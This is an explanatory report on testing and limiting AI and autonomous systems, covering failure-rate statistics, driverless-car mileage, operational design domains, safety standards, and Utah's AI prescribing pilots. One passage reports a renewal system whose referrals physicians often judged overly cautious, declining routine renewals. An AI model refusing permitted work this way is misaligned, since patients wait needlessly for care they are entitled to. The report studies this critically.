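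These studies are about searching for objects, and checking an AI system's answers may be easier or harder. If the effect carries over, supervisors will miss a larger share of errors as systems improve and errors become rarer. The total number of missed errors could still fall. If a system errs in 1% of 10,000 cases and its supervisor misses 30% of the errors, 30 get through. If the error rate fell to 0.1% and the supervisor missed half, five would get through.

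A detector can also help reviewers by making unfamiliar images less rare among those they check. In the earlier example, 2% of all images were unfamiliar, but 27% of the images that raised an alarm were. Suppose a reviewer who checks all 10,000 images misses 30% of the 200 unfamiliar ones, or 60. A reviewer who checks only the images that raised an alarm might miss 15% of the 180 unfamiliar ones among them, or 27. Adding the 20 that raised no alarm brings the total missed to 47, and the reviewer checks only a fifteenth as many images. If the detector caught only 80 of the 200, at least 120 would be missed, and checking every image would be safer.

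Taking over at short notice is harder than reviewing images, because the person also has to understand the situation and act. At 65 mph, a car travels about 95 feet every second, so a warning immediately before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes, leaves the driver no time to do either. Remote staff can do more for a driverless car that has already stopped, like the Zoox car that backed out of the fire scene with an employee's guidance. Human oversight therefore works best when the system can reach a safe state by itself and wait for help.

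The radiologists in the MASAI trial had no such time pressure, and they read every mammogram, so they could detect a cancer even if the program did not flag it.

### Which warnings suit which shifts

Ordinary software can catch the most obvious faults before the model runs by checking that an image file arrived, belongs to the right patient, and is bright enough. Ferdous recommends such a check for severe low light, where the model's own signals failed. These checks are less useful for damage like glass blur, which looks mild but causes many errors.

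Token probabilities and averages over several networks are reasonable warnings of error under moderate blur, glare or noise, provided the operator tests them on images with that kind of damage. New kinds of object require a detector, with a threshold based on how many false alarms the staff can handle. When only the mix of familiar cases changes, adaptive conformal prediction may maintain its target coverage rate.

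Errors caused by shortcuts are the hardest for a system to detect. A classifier that has learned to recognise camels by sand will label a cow on a beach "camel" with high confidence, because the sand is clearly visible. Sand appeared in the training photographs, so a distance score may be low, and other networks trained on the same photographs will probably give the same label. The surest way to find such errors is to have people label a random sample of the system's cases, including high-confidence ones.

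## How much testing a safety claim needs

A random sample of a system's cases can put an upper limit on its failure rate, even if the sample contains no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The Canadian statistician Hanley set out this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication.

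A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails exactly once in 10,000 cases would pass this test only 5% of the time. Even a system that fails a tenth as often would pass only about 74% of the time, so developers need some margin between the true failure rate and the claimed one. If one failure occurs, the same claim needs about 47,000 trials in total.

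Tests of language models are often much smaller. A model that shows no failures on 520 prompts could still fail as often as about 0.6% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audited eight sets of tests for harmful answers and found them large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose 30,000 video frames come from 100 drives, and a failure depends on something that lasts a whole drive, such as a dirty lens. The test is then closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 3%. Language models can also fail on a prompt they have already passed. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of a small model's repeated runs,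 even at the setting that should remove most randomness. Running many random prompts once each still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but passing a prompt once doesn't show that the model will pass it every time.

Finally, the trials must come from the conditions of use, since clean trials in daylight set no limit on the failure rate at night.

### Miles needed on the road

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The table shows how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

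| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three, and the mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of success if the cars really are 20% better. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a low death rate before the cars went on sale. Even Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are too few to compare death rates.

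In a mailing-list exchange, the software researcher Derek Jones objected to the assumption of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what could justify putting such a fleet on the road. A large fleet gathers evidence quickly, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. At the fatality rate of human drivers, about 96 people would die over those 8.8 billion miles.

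Engineers usually have other evidence before road testing begins, such as a simple, separately verified emergency-stop system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much such evidence could help. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The calculation assumes that, if they are wrong, the cars are only just worse than human drivers, because that possibility takes the most clean miles to rule out. The starting odds are 9 to 1 in the cars' favour and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles.

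If the engineers are only 10% sure at the start, testing has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The required mileage depends heavily on a judgement made before testing begins. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) defends using such judgements openly because it is "better to be candid than conservative". But initial confidence of 90% is hard to justify if a car's safety depends on a neural network that nobody can verify the way engineers verify an emergency stop.

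### What an average hides

Suppose a system is 99% accurate in the conditions that make up 98% of its use, and 50% accurate in the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 50% = 98.0%

Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of cases under common conditions and 50% under rare ones, and the rare conditions account for 2% of all cases. In 10,000 cases, it would make 98 errors in the common conditions and 100 in the rare ones. A random test of 500 cases would include only about ten from the rare conditions, so the tester could easily overlook the high error rate there.

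The remedy is to test each condition separately, but each then needs its own trials. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 cases in each of ten conditions takes 300,000 trials without a failure, or 30,000 per condition. If a condition makes up 2% of use, a tester would need about 1.5 million random cases to collect 30,000 examples of it. It is quicker to seek out rare conditions, then weight each condition's failure rate by its share of use to estimate the overall rate.

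Without other evidence, a tester has to allow that the system might always fail in an untested condition. If snow makes up 0.1% of use and nobody has tested the system in snow, no number of trials without a failure on dry roads can bring the upper limit on the overall failure rate below one in 1,000. To support a lower limit, the operator has to test the system in snow or keep it out of snow.

Testing by condition also requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe logs that record the software version, type of road, weather and speed for every decision. They studied a monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and some logs record that it failed but not how. They found that even calculations that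 looked cautious could, when based on these less detailed logs, make the monitor seem safer than the evidence justified.

### Combinations of changes

The number of conditions to test grows quickly when changes can occur together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the example of changing an image's scale, contrast and blur, with six levels of each, including no change. This gives 6³ = 216 combinations: the original, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Ten such changes would give about 60 million.

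Testers can reduce the work with a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every pair of levels from two different changes. Arif and colleagues instead ran tests with one or two changes and trained a second model to predict the results for combinations of three or four. On five image and language tasks, its estimates of average accuracy had an error of less than 7%, and the method required 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model. These estimates are accurate enough for deciding which combinations to examine first, but far too rough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

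A system can also pass every test of a single change and fail when two changes occur together. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four small open VLMs 1,500 questions about photographs. They used five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, and tested all 40 changes individually and all 400 pairings of an image change with a text change.

Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under each of 40 single changes, but it got 28.7% of them wrong in at least one case where two changes were combined. Qwen3-VL got 25.8% of 658 such questions wrong. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained character errors, but answered "brown" when both were true. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, so chance explains few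 of them.

The 28.7% is the share of questions that failed at least once in 400 tests each, not the chance that a user would get a wrong answer. Only 0.5% of all tests failed. If those failures had been spread randomly across the questions, about 87% of the questions would have failed at least once. Instead, they were concentrated in fewer questions, which failed about seven times each on average.

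Testing only the strongest changes missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 pairings at full strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at some other setting. This happened partly because the stronger text changes did not always alter the same words as the weaker ones.

### Testing without a clear boundary

Lohn doubts that neural networks have a clear boundary between good and poor performance, and without one they are harder to test. Even in familiar conditions, they fail far more often than the standards for critical systems allow. Aviation standards allow from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. A program that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour. If every error counted as a failure, even the least strict aviation standard would require 99.999997%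 accuracy. The largest *Perception Encoder* model, which is much newer than the networks Lohn discussed, scored 85.4% on ImageNet.

Counting every error as a failure is a strict standard, since a car can compare successive frames and different sensors. Lohn accepts that a system can be more reliable than its parts if it has proper redundancy and the parts fail independently. Networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so they may not fail independently.

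Lohn measured how accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions by applying ten kinds of damage, including blur, darkness and blocked patches, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ten strengths. The accuracy of five older networks mostly declined gradually. Speech recognition followed a similar pattern. Deep Speech 2, an older program, got 3.1% of words wrong in one set of clearly read speech, compared with 5.0% for people. Its error rate was 22.9% for speakers with Indian accents, compared with 22.2% for people, and 42.6% in simulated noise, compared with 31.3%.

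But a gradual decline in the average can conceal sudden failures. If 1,000 photographs each become unrecognisable abruptly, but at different levels of blur, average accuracy declines smoothly. Some averages do fall sharply, as some robots' success rates did in LIBERO-Plus when the camera moved. Lohn's results are good evidence against assuming that a boundary exists, but they do not rule one out for a particular system.

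Testers therefore need to measure performance at several distances from the training data. Lohn suggests grading conditions from familiar to very unfamiliar, estimating how often each grade will occur, and setting the required performance for each. Using invented numbers, suppose 90% of inputs are familiar and the system fails on 0.1% of them, 9% are slightly unfamiliar and it fails on 1% of them, and 1% are very unfamiliar and it fails on 20% of them. The overall failure rate is 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from the very unfamiliar inputs. Halving the failure rate on familiar inputs would lower the total only to about 0.34%, while keeping out half of the very unfamiliar inputs would lower it to 0.28%.

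A system that cannot safely stop still needs these measurements, even if it can detect unfamiliar inputs. Lohn's example is a car without a steering wheel, which has to swerve or stay on course however strange the scene is.

### Simulation, shadow operation and deliberate search

Simulation lets developers create rare conditions instead of waiting for them. By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million. But a simulated run without failures is evidence only about the scenes that the simulator reproduces well. If a car passes a million simulated scenes, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate in such scenes at three in a million. If one real scene in 1,000 contains something the simulator gets wrong, such as smoke, the limit for real driving is still near one in 1,000.

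Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that there is still no rigorous way to convert a simulator's realism into a measure of risk. Simulation is more convincing in paired tests because both runs share the simulator's faults. Developers can also check a simulator by recreating real drives in it and comparing the outcomes.

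In shadow operation, the system receives live inputs, but a person or an older system makes the decisions. Each input comes from the conditions of use and can count as a trial if someone later establishes the right answer. Shadow operation suits a program that reads medical images, because its answers do not change the next patient's scan. Running Google's mammography system in the background at British screening sites showed that it needed a new threshold.

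Shadow operation is less informative about driving. If a driver brakes where the shadow system would have continued, the recording cannot show whether continuing would have caused a crash. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with a monitor that does control the car, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to estimate what would otherwise have happened, including how other drivers would have reacted, and their estimate may be wrong.

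Deliberate search concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause failures. Wan and Wang ranked combinations of changes by how often they had caused failures in other models. With 25 tests per question, testing in this order found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and using covering arrays found 53% to 57%.

To estimate risk, testers have to weight each failure a search finds by how often its conditions occur in use, because the number of failures found is not a failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these could improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

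A search that finds no faults is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found some in an unsafe system. In one of Kaur's examples, a search finds faults in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the search found faults equally often in both, a clean result would leave the odds unchanged. Testers can estimate these rates by trying the search on systems whose faults they already know.

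### When an update voids old evidence

The rule of three applies only to one fixed system. *Certified Control* (2021) warns that a car's safety record loses its statistical force as soon as developers change the code. D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining a neural network can alter any of its answers, even if only the random seed changes.

The count of clean trials should restart from zero after any change to the weights, a language model's system prompt, the image processing or the sensors. The count can continue only if the developer can prove that a change does not affect the decisions being tested, as with a new colour for an on-screen button.

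Reusing stored cases can greatly reduce the work of testing an update. If a system's answers do not affect its next input, developers can run the new version on the same 30,000 labelled cases. Those cases must still resemble current use, and developers must not have used them to build or tune the update. Recorded drives are less useful because once the new software moves the car differently, the recording no longer matches what the car would see.

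Developers may also have reason to believe that an update has made the system no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much of the old record this belief lets developers reuse, for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. To support the same claim, the new version would need no further miles if engineers were certain it was no worse, about 19 million more miles without a death if they were 99% confident, and about 170 million if they were 80% confident. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the calculation no longer includes the engineers' separate 90% confidence that the version under test meets its safety target.

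A new city or season raises the same problem even if the software doesn't change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under their assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence of safety as about 120 summer ones.

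### Absolute and comparative yardsticks

All these calculations need a target. An absolute target is a fixed failure rate, like those in the aviation standards. It stays the same however careless the people who now do the job are, and engineers can divide it among the parts of a system. But it may be far stricter than what people achieve, so rejecting a car that misses it could lead to more deaths if the alternative is a more dangerous human driver.

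On the comparative view, a system is safe enough if it does at least as well as the people it replaces. This standard bears more directly on the practical choice between them, but the human failure rate is uncertain and changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many injuries and crashes go unreported.

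A weaker comparative claim needs less evidence. For a true failure rate r and a limit H, both per mile, Kalra and Paddock calculate the miles needed as

n = r × (2.49 / (H − r))²

where 2.49 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. If the cars are really 20% better than human drivers, proving that they are better takes 11 billion miles. Proving only that they are no more than 20% worse doubles the gap between r and H, so it takes a quarter as many, or about 2.8 billion. The MASAI trial of breast screening used a margin of this kind.

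Systems with equal average failure rates can also carry different risks. Lohn observes that variety among human operators gives some protection against the same failure affecting all of them at once, and that a fleet with shared software lacks this protection. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favours introducing driverless cars early so that roads become much safer sooner, and points out that this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between present and future users.

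Comparing a service with human drivers is the better way to measure whether it reduces harm overall. A separate absolute limit for each important condition would protect people such as road workers. Using both requires enough trials in roadworks as well as enough miles in total.

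## Setting the conditions under which a system may be used

Trials without a failure are evidence only about the conditions tested, so an operator who relies on them has to keep the system within those conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written statement of those conditions. The term comes from driverless cars, but a hospital or warehouse can write one too. The operator lists the conditions, decides how to check each one and what happens when one no longer holds, and sets rules for widening the conditions later.

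### A packing arm with a fixed camera

A hypothetical robot arm moves groceries from trays into boxes. Its only view comes from a camera on a frame two metres above the bench. Engineers have tested the arm with 40 products, under the lighting of one building, and with the camera's view shifted by up to two centimetres, measured at the bench. They use these tests to define the domain.

Each condition of use needs a number or a yes-or-no test, because nobody can tell when a condition such as "good lighting" is no longer met.

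| Condition | Limit | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | View displaced by less than 1 cm | Software finds four printed marks on the bench before every pick | Arm stops |
| Lighting | 300 to 1,000 lux | Light sensor beside the bench | Arm stops |
| People | Nobody inside the fence | Switch on the gate | Switch cuts power to the motors |
| Products | 40 items in their current packaging | Barcode, plus suppliers' notices of new packaging | Worker packs the item |
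| Lens | Clean | Picture of a test chart each morning | Worker cleans the lens |

None of these checks uses the neural network that guides the arm, because a network's confidence is not a reliable sign of when it is wrong. The limits are based on test results rather than on how the picture looks to staff, because damage that looks mild to a person can cause many errors.

The lens check is the least reliable check. Grease can settle on the lens an hour after the morning check, and the arm will then work outside its permitted conditions for the rest of the day. The engineers can check more often, or they can test the arm with greasy lenses and adjust the limit to match the results. If nobody can check a condition, the system will sooner or later operate outside it, so the tests have to include that case.

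If a ladder knocks the frame and tilts the camera by one degree, the view from two metres up shifts by about 3.5 centimetres. A worker glancing at the monitor might not notice, but the arm could close its gripper beside a jar instead of around it. Before the next pick, the software finds the marks outside the one-centimetre limit and stops the arm. The limit is half the range the engineers tested, which leaves room for measurement error. The arm also stops if a tray covers the marks, because the software cannot then check the camera's position.

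The arm must also stop safely. If it is holding a jar, it should stay still with its gripper closed, because any further movement would depend on the camera view it has just lost. A warning light comes on and a worker takes over packing by hand, so one must be available. A technician then puts the camera back, confirms the position of the marks and runs some test picks before restarting the arm.

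The manager may prefer to leave the camera in its new position, perhaps to make room for a conveyor. That would change the domain, so the arm would need new trials with the camera there.

A moving system has less time to react before it leaves its domain. A car that needs 20 seconds to reach a safe stopping place travels about 1,900 feet in that time at 65 mph. If the car cannot detect fog that far ahead, its operator has to rely on forecasts and keep it off the road earlier. An outside authority can also narrow the domain, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

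### Standards for vehicles

Standards bodies have worked out these ideas in most detail for cars. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and none of the five described here sets a failure rate that every car must meet.

SAE J3016 provides the vocabulary, including the term "operational design domain", and sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels differ mainly in who handles the fallback. At Level 2, a person supervises throughout. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but has to take over on request. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself, such as a stop at the roadside. Level 4 therefore describes who is in charge within the domain and doesn't measure how well the car drives.

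ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, provides a common format for describing the domain. It arranges conditions in a hierarchy, so that "rain" can be broken down into stated intensities and a road into its type, surface and markings. According to prostep ivip's *Fact Sheet*, buyers and regulators can refer to a minimum set of these conditions when they purchase a system. But the standard doesn't cover how to monitor the conditions or the basic procedures for testing them, so a company could describe its domain correctly and still sell a car that cannot detect when it has left that domain.

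ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, including those caused by brittleness. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software that departs from its design. But a camera dazzled by low sun, or a network that mistakes smoke for open road, may be working as designed. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for "triggering conditions" such as low sun and smoke, and for foreseeable misuse. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. However, developers cannot count the unknown scenarios, and they set their own criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

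ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both of these standards to machine learning in vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify what its training and test data must cover, analyse its errors and keep monitoring it after release. For the packing arm, the equivalent would be a written requirement that the test data include every product at both ends of the lighting range.

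UL 4600 concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. One claim in the packing arm's case might be that the arm never begins a pick with the camera out of place. Three smaller claims support it:

- The software can locate the marks to within two millimetres, as measurements confirm.
- It checks them before every pick, as the logs confirm.
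- The arm stops when the check fails, as it did in 200 trials in which engineers moved the camera on purpose.

Writing out the argument shows that it assumes the marks don't move. If someone replaces the bench top and sticks the marks on slightly to the left, a camera in the wrong position will pass the check.

UL 4600 also requires developers to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim after release. In this case, they could review recordings for picks that began with a displaced camera. One such pick would disprove the claim, even if the arm picked up the jar correctly. Accident counts would not include that pick, just as crash rates do not include a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything.

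The weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want it to succeed. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, but an assessor can judge only the argument and evidence supplied, and a well-written case can rest on little testing.

### The law in December 2026

The robustness duty in the European Union's AI Act does not yet bind anyone. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems have to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. They also have to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans, among other means, to achieve this.

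The start date depends on the type of system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending law postponed both dates and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes companies' heavier than expected burden partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that would help them comply.

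The amending law also narrows what counts as a safety function, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that detects people inside the packing arm's fence would have one, while a network that only picks groceries would not. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, the classification depends heavily on how the company describes its product.

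Article 15 does not specify how much robustness is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. In practice, a provider could declare a single average. A declared accuracy of 95% would be of little use to the buyer of a robot arm if accuracy fell to 17% when the camera was moved. Article 13 helps because it requires instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the declared accuracy. A provider who follows this requirement carefully will write something close to an operational design domain.

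American medical device rules address the separate problem of how to update a system after approval. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

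Such a plan could help with the problem Google's mammography system had in Britain, where new images required a new threshold. A manufacturer might commit in advance to collecting a fixed number of mammograms from each new type of scanner, resetting the threshold, and releasing the change only if detection and false alarms stay within stated limits. The plan settles what new results the manufacturer needs before anyone knows whether they will be favourable, which makes it harder to relax the requirements afterwards. It does not make the old test results valid for the new version. The FDA's document contains recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach.

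### Whether a chatbot can have a domain

A general chatbot's users can type anything, in any language, so its operator cannot list the inputs in advance. BSI's *Road vehicles* describes the domain of a Level 5 car as "unlimited", meaning the car can operate everywhere. An operator who offers a chatbot for every purpose makes a similar claim, and no set of tests can cover all those uses.

Operators can try to limit a chatbot's inputs with a filter, often a second model that selects which messages the chatbot may answer. Filters are worth using, but they receive the same unfamiliar messages as the chatbot and can be just as brittle, as ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was. They therefore need their own tests and published error rates.

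Terms of use that tell people not to rely on a chatbot for medical advice are an even weaker limit. Like the condition that the packing arm's lens stay clean between morning checks, they are not enforced, and a worried person can still ask. The tests should therefore include medical questions whatever the terms say.

Limiting what a system can do is easier than limiting the inputs it receives. An airline's chatbot might accept any message but be able only to rebook a flight, issue a voucher up to a fixed value, or pass the customer to a person. Ordinary software can check each action against the airline's rules before carrying it out. The chatbot may still misunderstand a customer, but these limits cap the cost of its mistakes.

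That approach fails when the answer itself can do harm. If a chatbot advises someone with a severe asthma attack to wait until tomorrow, there is no later action for software to block. An operator can therefore limit a general chatbot's actions to a defined domain, but can hardly limit its advice that way. An operator whose chatbot still gives advice on everything should at least test the dangerous topics separately and have clinicians review samples of real conversations.

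### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a much narrower arrangement. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A state office can temporarily relax particular Utah rules for such pilots if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

The system is limited in both the cases it handles and the treatments it can prescribe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the patients are adults in Utah, the system does not cover severe acne, and it works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance, all applied to the skin, so an odd message cannot lead to a prescription for an unlisted drug.

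The remaining errors are choosing wrongly from the list and accepting patients who should be outside the domain. Rosacea can look like acne, and some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, so the system depends on both the pictures and the patient's answers. Patients take the photographs themselves, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that they upload several in different lighting. This should help, but the company still has far less control over the pictures than it would with a camera on a frame.

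Oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily after the fact. According to some accounts, this stage ends at the 500th patient, while KSL reports that it covers about 500 more. After that, physicians review a sample of prescriptions each week.

The first stage can catch an error before it reaches a patient, and the second can usually catch it within about a day. That delay is acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but would not be for a drug that could stop someone's heart. In the third stage, an error outside the sample is found only if the patient reports a problem, perhaps at one of the weekly check-ins. Patients who are not improving go to a clinician.

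One hundred patients are too few to establish a low error rate, since even a perfect record would be compatible with errors in 3% of cases. The company also says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, clinicians might have chosen differently for fewer than 20 of every 500 patients. Some of those disagreements will be matters of taste, because two dermatologists can reasonably prefer different creams. A reviewer who sees the system's choice first may also tend to accept it, so the agreement rate would be more convincing if some reviewers wrote down their own choice before seeing the system's.

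### What moves a pilot to the next stage

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clinical tool normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before it moves to lighter monitoring. A tool that misses the benchmark stays at its current stage. The state's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, also asks companies how they will return to an earlier stage if results get worse.

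An older Utah pilot shows why the benchmark needs to be set carefully. Since late 2025, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. The first version of the agreement allowed the system to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. With 191 drugs on the list, that is an average of 1.3 prescriptions per drug, and the system could have advanced for all of them after renewing mostly routine blood-pressure pills. The state changed the rule so that the system now advances separately for each group of drugs, after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

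Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The system declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians judged 31% of the referrals it made on clinical grounds to be "overly cautious", which could be up to 9% of all cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

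A company executive said Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. That would save some patients a wait, but it would probably also approve some renewals that a physician would have stopped. The state office requires companies to treat a referral to a person as correct behaviour and says its agreements give them no incentive to refer fewer cases. Reviewers should therefore test a tuned version on new cases and count unsafe approvals as well as needless referrals.

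In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was live. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped plan the acne pilot.

The acne agreement, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service and limits the regulatory relief to the services Nolla proposed. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

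### Comparing uses by risk

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for more evidence when a mistake would hurt people badly or would be difficult to reverse. The chance of catching an error in time matters as well. For a given kind of error,

expected harm per case = error rate × chance that nobody catches it × severity

In an invented example, a photo-search app is wrong 5% of the time, users notice 90% of its errors, and each missed error has a severity of 1. A medical program is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but half its errors go unnoticed, and each of those has a severity of 1,000. Although the medical program's error rate is one-fiftieth of the app's, its expected harm is 0.5 per case, a hundred times the app's 0.005.

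The error rate in this formula is more trustworthy when there is more control over the inputs. The rate measured in testing should hold in use for a camera bolted in place with a fixed list of products, but it may not for a public chatbot. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Use | Serious error | Chance of catching it in time | Control over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo search | Wrong picture | High | Low |
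| Packing arm behind a fence | Broken goods | High | High |
| Acne prescribing, weekly samples | Irritated skin, or another disease left untreated | Medium | Medium |
| Mammogram program, with a radiologist reading every image | Missed cancer | Medium | High |
| Driverless car | Death | Low | Medium |
| General chatbot asked about symptoms | Death | Low | Low |

Photo search needs few conditions despite its uncontrolled inputs, because its errors are obvious and do little harm. The driverless car needs strict conditions, which its operator can impose by choosing the roads and weather it drives in. The chatbot has the worst combination in the table. Someone who asks it whether a symptom is urgent is poorly placed to notice a wrong answer, though they can ignore the advice or ask someone else, and might otherwise have relied on a web search.

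A use's place in the table can also change. If the clinic stops having a radiologist read every mammogram, it is much less likely to catch an error, even though the program and its inputs have not changed.

### What limits cost

Every limit also keeps out some cases the system would have handled well. The packing arm will sometimes stop because of a shadow across one of its marks, and if this happens ten times a day, staff may be tempted to switch the check off. When a renewal goes to a physician needlessly, the patient has to wait for it. In the Thai eye clinics, where a specialist's answer could take ten weeks, a stricter rule for rejecting photographs would have made more people wait.

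Delay can do more harm than this if the system is better than what people have now. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a month, in which human staff make 20 serious errors, and a new system might make either 10 or 40. Waiting six months would allow 60 avoidable errors if the system makes 10 a month, while using it everywhere for those six months would add 120 if it makes 40. On these numbers, immediate full use leads to fewer expected errors than waiting only if the chance that the system is the better one exceeds two-thirds.

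A six-month trial on 5% of cases would limit the harm from a bad system. The bad version would make about 12 errors in those cases, compared with six by staff, so the trial would add six errors instead of the 120 added by full deployment. The good version would make about three, and the difference between three and 12 is usually large enough to detect. However, the other 95% of cases would go without the better system, so 57 of the 60 errors it could prevent would still occur. Widening the trial as results come in would prevent more of these errors, and having a person approve early decisions would further reduce the harm from a bad system.

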